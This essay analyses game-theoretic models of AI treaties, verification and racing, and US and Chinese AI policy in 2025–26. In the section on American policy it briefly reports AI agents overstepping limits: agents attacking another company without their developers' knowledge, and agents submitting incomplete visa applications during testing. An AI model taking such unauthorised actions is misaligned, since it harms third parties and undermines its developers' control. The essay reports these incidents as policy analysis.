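AI might cause a dangerous shift in power. If superintelligence gave the first state to own it a decisive military advantage, other states would have to rely on that state's promise not to use it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument here and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before any state develops superintelligence. The same problem can undermine an agreement to pause. A leading state that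 stops while its rival secretly continues may be unable to enforce the original terms.

Chips are an awkward thing to offer a state in return for joining, because they are a source of power as well as wealth. Powell counts bargaining over sources of power as another commitment problem, and gives the example of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A concession makes the other side stronger, so it can ask for more later. A government that lifts export controls to get a rival to sign should therefore expect the rival to reopen the terms.

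Learning more about a rival doesn't always make an agreement more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. Talks between Washington and Beijing could likewise convince one side that the other will never stop.

### How quickly must inspectors catch a cheat?

States can sometimes hold each other to an agreement by threatening to abandon it if anyone cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how long a state can benefit from cheating before the others find out.

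Suppose that two states each get a benefit of 1 a year while both keep the agreement, and 0.4 a year if both race. A state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other state detects it. The agreement then ends, and both race permanently. Each government discounts the future at a rate of 0.2 a year, so a benefit that comes a year later is worth about 18 percent less.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. If detection takes T years, cheating is worth

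7.5 − 5.5 × e^(−0.2T)

The 7.5 is what a state would get from cheating if it were never caught, 1.5 ÷ 0.2. Detection cuts its payoff from 1.5 to 0.4 in every later year, a loss worth 5.5 at the moment of detection and less when discounted to the start. Cheating is worth no more than 5 if T is at most about 3.9 years, so these governments could tolerate fairly slow inspectors.

The calculation changes if a state that cheats can keep some of its gains after being caught. For example, a state that has trained a more capable model still has the model when the agreement collapses.

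| Value of the lasting lead at detection | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years |
| 3 | none |

If the lead is worth 3, a state that cheats and is caught at once gets 2 from the race that follows and 3 from its lead, the same 5 it would have got by complying. Any delay in detection then makes cheating worthwhile. If the lead is worth more than 3, even instant detection won't deter cheating unless the other state can impose a further penalty or take the lead away. This is another form of Powell's problem, because the lead is a sudden shift in power.

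The payoffs are invented, but the comparison shows what a forecaster needs to estimate. Even if satellites would find a secret data centre within two years, the forecaster needs to know how much two years of secret work would be worth once everyone knew about it.

### Deals that last are harder to reach

Fearon's later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), lets the two states choose among several possible agreements instead of considering only one. He argues that when governments care more about the future, they find a deal easier to enforce but harder to agree on. A government that cheats loses more if cooperation would have lasted a long time. But each government also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer.

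Suppose the two states can choose between two versions of the agreement. One gives the first state 1.2 a year and the second 0.8, and the other reverses this. Both states race and get 0.4 a year until one of them accepts the version that is worse for it. A state that holds out loses 0.4 a year compared with accepting its worse version. If its rival gives in, the state that held out gains 0.4 a year forever, which is worth 2 at a discount rate of 0.2.

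A state is indifferent between waiting and giving in when its rival gives in at a rate of 0.2 a year, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. In the equilibrium where both states give in at this rate, they take an average of 2.5 years to agree. If the discount rate falls to 0.1, the better version is worth twice as much, each state gives in at half the rate, and the average wait rises to five years. The longest permissible detection delay in the earlier example also doubles, from 3.9 to 7.9 years.

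A long stalemate may therefore mean that the governments don't want an agreement, or that they expect one to last and are bargaining hard over its terms. Negotiators could make the terms matter less by writing an agreement that expires after a few years. But a state would then have less to lose by cheating, especially near the expiry date.

Unequal terms also make enforcement harder. The state that gets only 0.8 a year has less to lose if the agreement ends, so its rival must detect its cheating within 2.3 years instead of 3.9. A concession that persuades one state to sign may therefore weaken the other's reason to comply.

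### What inspectors learn

A state may not want inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating quickly, even though faster detection would seem to solve much of this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is this "transparency-security trade-off", in which monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them.

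The evidence for this argument comes from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the rivalry among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The argument is that two states that would save money by disarming often don't because no level of inspection satisfies both, even though both may want the agreement.

The trade-off depends on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, according to which agreements are most likely when outsiders can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology has not spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition.

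Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would pass these tests. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nothing in the economy would yet depend on its product. They suggest keeping the chips used to train it apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors at one site learn little about the other. This seems too optimistic about the present industry, because the companies nearest to superintelligence train each new model to sell to customers and governments. Inspectors would be inspecting a commercial product and, in some cases, a military supplier. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computation.

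Special hardware might ease the trade-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how someone has used the chip or block a forbidden use. In principle, such a chip could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without showing inspectors anything else. Two blocs of states that distrusted each other could each supply their own version of the processor, and the chip would work only when the two versions agreed.

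Someone would still have to check the chips for tampering, and Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of one in a thousand. If a government had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. If it had tampered with ten, the chance would be only 1 percent. Sampling at this rate might deter a large secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

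### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

How much verification an agreement needs depends on why states would cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so each will cheat whenever it can get away with it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

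Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. A government that understood these risks would race only because it expected others to.

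In one illustration, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q, its expected value is 10q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even poor verification would give a state enough confidence in its rival to cooperate.

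The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would keep the agreement. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help. A government might well put the figure that high if it felt confident of controlling the system and surviving any attack. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States builds a system if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't.

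The third danger, that control of a superintelligent system would threaten a country's checks and balances, may not deter the person making the decision. A leader who expects to be the one in control may see the threat to those checks as a reason to build the system. Selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders act to stay in office, gives no reason to expect otherwise.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to work on safety while its rival continues always loses by this measure, so both cut safety to the minimum. The result follows almost directly from the measure, which leaves out the harm that an unsafe system would do to its owner. The justification is that governments treat defeat by a rival as immediate and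 loss of control as a distant possibility. That may describe how governments think now, but their beliefs can change.

In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, each state either keeps a treaty or defects, and outcomes are all or nothing. They conclude that the treaty could be stable under reasonable assumptions. In any model of this kind, if winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0, a state that values the treaty at 0.6 will keep it unless defecting gives it more than a 60 percent chance of winning. Hardware that exposes or blocks cheating lowers that chance. They acknowledge that two choices and two outcomes are a simplification. A state that could cheat a little, and stop if anyone noticed, would be harder to deter than one that had to risk everything.

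### When rivals pace themselves without a treaty

In the models above, the danger is fixed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a danger that grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. They ask when two competing firms that maximise profit would slow down without any outside authority, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

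At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

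A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both move only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). Both firms therefore prefer that they both race rather than both keep to the threshold if the hazard is lower than the difference in growth, (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that expects its rival to race regardless gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing to the threshold speed, since its rival's progress will hurt it either way. It will slow down only if the hazard is greater than this loss and it is ahead of its rival. If it is not ahead, its rival's system will still determine the level of danger after it slows down.

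These two comparisons divide the possibilities into three regions, which have the following boundaries when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the real, changing hazard does.

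In the middle region, the outcome depends on expectations, as it did in Roussel and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader slows down and both stay safe. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races, although both firms would prefer to pace.

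Even in the "only pacing" region, the leader keeps racing if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research is almost as fast as development.

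Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor danger. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can react, and keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

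Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is in the lowest region, and survives any lag when the hazard is high enough. In between, pacing works only if the lag is within a limit. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9 used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. These units don't correspond to years, but the comparison shows that disclosure must be much faster when the technology is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators watch their internal work.

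*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that transparency can also backfire. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can stop and expect the other to follow in time. Each firm may also suspect that the other is a type that never stops, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, though very fast news removes this temptation to wait.

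States differ from these firms in ways that could shift the forecast in either direction. The firms lose only their profits in a disaster, while a government would also lose its citizens, which should make it more cautious. But unlike the firms, governments don't know the hazard or where the threshold lies, and players in the threshold experiments cooperated badly when they were unsure where the threshold was.

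### When deterring cheats discourages joining

A state that doubts its rivals will ask for strict monitoring and heavy penalties, but these also make the agreement less attractive to join. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out this conflict for a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. In its main example, each state gets 2.5 from cooperating, before the cost of monitoring, and 1 from racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if it succeeds. To deter one, monitoring must have about a 32 percent chance of catching it before the follower overtakes the leader.

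Finding a secret project gets harder over time. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a project that starts later needs less time to catch up. Inspectors then have less time to find it and need a larger budget to have the same chance of doing so.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
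|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither state would pay for the inspections. The agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost until month 32. If it cost twice as much, neither state would join. The monitoring cost covers only resources. Including the secrets that inspectors might learn would make the agreement end sooner.

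The calculation also assumes that the leader would resume development after catching the follower cheating. When the model uses a much higher estimate of the danger, an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if a race begins at the start, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until safety research has made a race less dangerous, about six months into the pause. If a race is dangerous enough, a threat to start one is hard to believe, which is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's expectation that the danger alone will enforce an agreement.

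Penalties create a similar conflict, because a penalty large enough to deter cheating can also deter a state that means to comply from joining. Suppose joining is worth 3 more to a state than staying out, and cheating would gain it 2. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be at least 20 to deter cheating. Now suppose the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will be penalized even though it meant to comply, perhaps because inspectors make a mistake or a company breaks the rules without its knowledge. Its expected loss is 4, which is more than the 3 it gains by joining, so it refuses to join.

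If inspectors caught half of all cheats without making more mistakes, a penalty of 4 would be enough. The government's expected loss would fall to 0.8, and it would join. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, but it also means more intrusive inspection, which some states will refuse for security reasons.

### Punishing the leader who cheats

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith proposed a narrower penalty in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000). Under it, other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who breaks an agreement, but resume cooperation once someone else takes over. The country's citizens can end the punishment by replacing the leader. If they can do so easily, the leader risks her job by cheating, so other states have more reason to trust her.

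Suppose a leader would gain 1 by cheating and values staying in office at 4. If the cooperation lost by cheating gives her a 50 percent chance of losing office, she expects to lose 2, so she keeps the agreement. If a small group of loyal officials protects her and the chance is 10 percent, she expects to lose 0.4, so she cheats. The theory predicts that leaders whose supporters can easily replace them will make more believable promises.

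This kind of punishment could also make joining less frightening, because a country doesn't have to suffer indefinitely for one leader's decision. But it works best when the gains from cheating don't outlast the leader. If a leader secretly builds a more capable AI system, her successor inherits it. The country could then dismiss her, regain the other states' cooperation and keep the lead. To prevent this, other states would have to demand that the successor give up the system before they resumed cooperation, and they would need a way to confirm that no copies remained. The threat is also weaker against a president in her final term, who will soon leave office anyway.

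### Two treaties that members left

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, the inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal, and announced it again in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

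Inspectors found the discrepancy quickly, so slow detection doesn't explain the failure. The case fits the version of the detection example in which cheating wins a lead worth more than 3. A government that believes a bomb will protect it permanently may accept years of sanctions to get one. The weapons also outlasted the leader who first tested them, as we would expect if successors inherit what a cheating leader built.

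The other case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and American intelligence officials later said the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied breaking the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

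According to the United States, Russia tested for several years before the United States publicly accused it, and about five more years passed before the United States withdrew. The detection example assumes immediate retaliation, but here the response took at least as long as the discovery. Such delays also matter in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the agreement ends about four months earlier if restarting development takes one month longer. A forecaster should therefore ask both how soon a government would find a violation and how soon it would act on it.

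Neither case tests the theory well, since other theories could explain both and the treaties are on this list because they lost a member. American officials also had a reason to withdraw that was unrelated to Russian cheating. They complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned.

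## What happens to a forecast when preferences change?

Every model described so far requires information about what each government wants. A forecaster collects that information on a particular day, but states may take years to negotiate and ratify an agreement. In the meantime, a government may change its mind or appear to have changed it.

### Four kinds of change

When a government that opposed limits on AI starts to support them, people usually say that its preferences have changed, which could mean any of four things. The government may have new goals, for example caring more about safety and less about economic growth. It may have the same goals but now believe that a catastrophe is more likely than it thought. The country may have a new leader with different supporters to satisfy. Or the government may have changed only what it says, to get better terms abroad or to calm voters at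 home.

The differences matter because the same announcement can lead to opposite decisions. In the five-state example, state A argued for 10, a weak limit on AI training. Suppose it now announces support for 60 and the negotiators settle on 60. As before, an agreement is worth 1 to a state that gets exactly what it wants and 0.01 less for every point of distance, and A expects 0.75 from staying out. If A now wants 60, the agreement is worth 1.00 and A joins. If A still wants 10 and said 60 to please its voters, the agreement is worth 0.50 and A refuses.

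A state's decision can also change while its announced position stays the same. Suppose A still wants 10 and says so, but it now thinks a race would be more dangerous, which lowers the value of staying out from 0.75 to 0.65. An agreement at 40 is worth 0.70 to A, so it would sign terms it would have refused before. A has good reason to hide this change, because the others might offer it less if they knew.

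### What the bargaining models can represent

If A moves from 10 to 60 and nothing else changes, the weighted mean of the five positions rises from 35.7 to 56.0 and the weighted median from 40 to 60. The mean rises steadily as A moves, while the median stays at 40 until A passes 40.

| A's position | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.7 | 40 |
| 25 | 41.8 | 40 |
| 40 | 47.9 | 40 |
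| 60 | 56.0 | 60 |
| 80 | 64.2 | 70 |

The mean rises by about 0.4 for every point that A's position rises, because A has 80 of the total weight of 197. The median doesn't move until A passes B at 40. It then rises point for point with A until A passes C at 70, and stays at 70 after that. An error in estimating A's position therefore doesn't change the median forecast if the true and estimated positions are both below 40, but if both are between 40 and 70, the forecast is off by the full size of the error.

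Bueno de Mesquita's models can produce a move like this on their own only when other actors in the model persuade or threaten A. Players in the Predictioneer's Game also revise their beliefs, but only about one another, not about AI. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals, neither model would reflect it until the forecaster stopped the run and entered new numbers.

The forecaster has to enter an election result by hand too. If the actors are states, a new leader may change a state's position, salience and resolve scores all at once. If they are parties and ministries within one country, the election mainly changes how much influence each has.

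The models handle tactical shifts best, at least those aimed at other negotiators. Bueno de Mesquita explains that the expected-utility model uses the position an actor declares, while the newer model can use either that or the actor's ideal point, the outcome it would choose if it could dictate the result. He concedes that true ideal points are hard to know. He also allows for an actor that pretends to be inflexible to win larger concessions, since the model can make it more flexible in later rounds if holding out proves too damaging. Statements meant for voters are harder to handle, because voters aren't players in a model of states.

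### Ranges, simulations and scenarios

The simplest precaution is to enter a range instead of a single number. If specialists place A between 5 and 15, the weighted mean lies between 33.7 and 37.8 and the median stays at 40. But specialists describe the government they know, and few would extend the range to 60 for a government that has always argued for 10. If they did, the range would be too wide to be useful.

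Repeated simulation with varied inputs goes further. Some critics complained that Bueno de Mesquita's models ignored the experts' uncertainty about their own estimates, and he replied that he had been varying the inputs this way for more than ten years. That is a fair answer about measurement error, but it doesn't address governments whose preferences change after the experts have measured them correctly.

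If each of the five positions is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation of 10 points, A has less than a one in a million chance of being at 60 or above, but governments reverse themselves much more often than that.

The usual simulation also draws each actor's position separately, so errors in one direction partly cancel errors in the other. In the example, 95 percent of the simulated means fall within about 11 points of 35.7. But a serious AI incident would probably push several governments the same way at once. If all five positions always moved together, the errors would not cancel and the interval would extend almost 20 points on either side. Ignoring such common shocks therefore makes the reported interval much too narrow.

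The third remedy is to write separate scenarios, run the model on each and give each a probability. The forecaster should then average the probabilities of the event, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of staying at 10 and a 0.2 chance of moving to 60. If A has a 0.1 chance of joining in the first scenario and a 0.7 chance in the second, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. Averaging the two medians would be a mistake, because it would give a forecast of 44, an outcome that neither scenario produces.

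If the probability of the second scenario were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the forecast would rise to 0.34. The bargaining model doesn't provide this probability, so the most important number in the forecast comes from outside the model. Scenarios also can't account for a change that nobody thought to include.

New leaders are the easiest of the four changes to treat this way, because many countries hold elections on known dates and polls are available. The question's deadline determines which leaders the forecaster has to consider. A question about whether the United States will ratify a treaty by 31 December 2028 closes three weeks before the next president takes office. If the deadline were a year later, the forecaster would need a scenario for each plausible successor.

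### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American policy on AI seems to have undergone each kind of change except, perhaps, a change of goals. The first change came from a new leader rather than new information about AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

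The next shift, in June 2026, looks more like a change of belief. Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models.

Trump had more reason to worry about AI that summer. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked another company without their developers' knowledge. Yet in mid-September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). If beliefs about risk were driving policy, his position should have hardened.

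On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to the Hungarian news site 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), the accord appears to have no enforcement mechanism and to let the companies choose their own evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump rejected stricter rules, citing the goals he started with, competing with China and protecting economic growth. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the accord was meant to assure the American public that the technology could be trusted, which makes it sound largely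 tactical.

His position on cooperating with China also shifted. In late September he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Within a week he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The best evidence that the incidents changed anyone's beliefs comes from October. Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory incident reporting for AI developers. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he cited incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing.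 But he also said the government should avoid holding developers back. He seems to have become more worried about damage to other people's computer systems, which is very different from fearing that nobody will be able to control AI.

The United States sent conflicting signals on AI within a single week in November. On the 16th the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. On the 19th Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. On the 20th he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and adds that he gave no details.

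His remark about the technology being too powerful suggests a new belief, but he also had tactical reasons to make it. His trip had produced few concrete results, technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm voters in both parties had shown they opposed building data centres without limit. He promised at the same briefing to keep building data centres.

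Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave little sign that goals had changed. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect their leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He also argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that becomes more afraid of another country's AI can therefore decide to race harder.

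Even the agreement on military decisions was less of a change than it looked. Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American position on this narrow point has stayed the same under a new president.

By December the administration was working out how to apply the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The next day, the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump did not share the fear of AI escaping human control and said nobody could slow its development.

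A forecaster should revise much more after politically risky acts than after remarks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the announcement of joint guardrails she put the chance of a real change in Trump's beliefs at 0.2. If his beliefs had changed, he would make such an announcement with probability 0.8. If they hadn't, he might still make it with probability 0.4, because voters were worried. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the chance of a real change to only 0.33. Now suppose that he also proposed a legal limit on American companies' training runs, which he would do with probability 0.5 if his beliefs had changed and 0.05 if they hadn't. The chance would then rise to 0.83.

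No such act had followed by early December. The accord, the incident reports and the agreement on military decisions all leave American companies free to train models as large as they like, so the United States has stayed close to 0 on the five-state scale throughout. A forecaster who moved it to 30 or 40 because of the word "guardrails" would probably be mistaking a tactic for a change in preferences.

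Future changes may come from Congress as well as the president. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, which leaves Trump less room to deliver on deals with China. This changes whose approval he needs, even if his own preferences stay the same. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as they were both in power.

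### Did the incidents move other governments?

There is little evidence that the incidents of summer 2026 changed what other governments say they want. To show such a change, a forecaster would need a government's statements on the same question from before and after, and preferably an official who cited the incidents as the reason, as Clayton did.

China's statements don't pass that test. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, so Xi's statement doesn't show that runaway agents have made him more worried since then, though he may be.

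444 reports that speakers at the United Nations Security Council warned that the dangers are real and immediate and that no country can manage them alone. Those warnings may have influenced governments in private, but they don't commit any government to a limit. For now, it would be a mistake to raise every country's position in a model on the assumption that the incidents alarmed them all.

### Simulating an American exit

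If the United States changed its position, other states would have to decide whether to change theirs. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) is one of the more thorough attempts to model this kind of reaction. Trump had first announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave that agreement. The paper uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors follow fixed rules and react to one another. It has 162 actors, with the European Union counted as one.

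The Paris Agreement asks each country to pledge emission cuts every five years. In the model, the size of a country's pledge is

own willingness + reciprocity × (trusted promises + perceived past cuts) ÷ 2

A country's own willingness comes from its first real pledge. Reciprocity runs from 0, for a country that ignores the others, to 1, for one that matches them fully. Trusted promises are what the others now pledge, discounted for doubts about whether they will comply. Perceived past cuts are the cuts the others seem to have made already.

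Reciprocity can greatly change how much countries contribute. If identical countries trust one another completely and would each cut emissions by 1 point on their own, reciprocity of 0.5 raises each country's cut to 2 points, because each responds to the others' responses. Reciprocity of 0.9 raises it to 10. When a large country stops contributing, the same process lowers the others' contributions.

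Sælen and colleagues compared three cases, in which the United States stayed in the agreement, left for one presidential term or left for two. A one-term exit delayed its cuts by four years and a two-term exit by ten. In both exit cases, a new president then rejoined at once and returned to the Obama administration's level of ambition. Because nobody knows how strongly countries reciprocate or how well they comply, the researchers tried 1,054,152 combinations of values across these cases.

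| Share of runs that kept warming below 2°C | US stays | US out for one term | US out for two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries may never weaken their pledges | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Countries may weaken their pledges | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

A one-term exit roughly halved the share of successful runs, and a two-term exit cut it by about four-fifths. These shares are not probabilities, because a run in which no country ever complies counts as much as one in which most do. Sælen warned in Carbon Brief's *Four more years of Donald Trump could 'delay global emissions cuts'* that the scenarios are not all equally likely. Comparing the columns is more informative than looking at any single figure.

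An American exit did the most damage where the agreement would otherwise have worked best. Other countries carried on as before if there was no reciprocity, but with very high reciprocity, a ten-year American delay eventually pushed back global zero emissions by about ten years. In one of the more optimistic settings, the exit affected other countries' emissions more than America's own from about 2040.

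The direction of this effect depends on the researchers' choice to leave out negative reciprocity, in which countries do less when others do more. Many economic models of free riding predict negative reciprocity, and if they are right, other countries might respond to an American exit by doing more. On AI, the United States and China may well reciprocate, since each fears pausing alone, while smaller states may be more tempted to free ride. A forecaster would have to choose a different value of reciprocity for each group.

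The model also measures how much countries do, and no other country in it leaves the agreement. An earlier simulation, *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, dealt with membership directly by modeling who would join a climate club, a small group of countries committed to cutting emissions, if the United States led such clubs, was willing to follow others into them, or stayed out whatever happened. According to Sælen and colleagues, the lack of American leadership held the clubs back considerably, but it mattered less whether the United States was willing to follow or stayed out. If AI agreements work similarly, a president who merely stops objecting to them may not bring in many other states.

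For a while, events matched the one-term case. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and no other country followed. President Biden brought it back in February 2021 with a more ambitious pledge than Obama's. Then Trump won the 2024 election and ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026.

None of the simulation's three cases has the United States leave, return and leave again. Its rule for trust also seems too forgiving for that history. Each review of a country's compliance covers two years and counts for half of its credibility, and its earlier record counts for the other half. If governments fully trust the reviews, a country that starts at 0 and complies for four years reaches 0.75. Two years of failure cut this to 0.38, and two good years bring it back to 0.69. This rule may be reasonable for a country that missed a target by accident,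 and the model treats all failures as accidents. Governments that have watched the United States withdraw twice are more likely to consider who will win its next election.

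## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Even with correct information about what every government wants, a forecast will fail if the model produces the wrong answer from it. The best-known evidence that these models work is a figure from Bueno de Mesquita, who reports that his expected-utility model was accurate about 90 percent of the time in more than 1,700 cases, citing evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. Bueno de Mesquita's host at a 2009 Carnegie Council talk repeated the figure and credited him with foreseeing the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Gulf War.

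### What did the 90 percent measure?

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the 90 percent figure doesn't show that the model improved on the government analysts who supplied its inputs. According to Feder's 1995 evaluation, those analysts' own forecasts were also right about 90 percent of the time.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out part of what Feder found. Feder found that the model and the analysts were each exactly right or close in about 90 percent of cases, but that the model was exactly right in about 60 percent and the analysts in only about 30 percent.

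Feder also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right. He must have meant disagreements about the exact outcome, unless his percentages are very rough. If the model and the analysts each missed the target in 10 cases out of a hundred, they were right about the target equally often when they disagreed.

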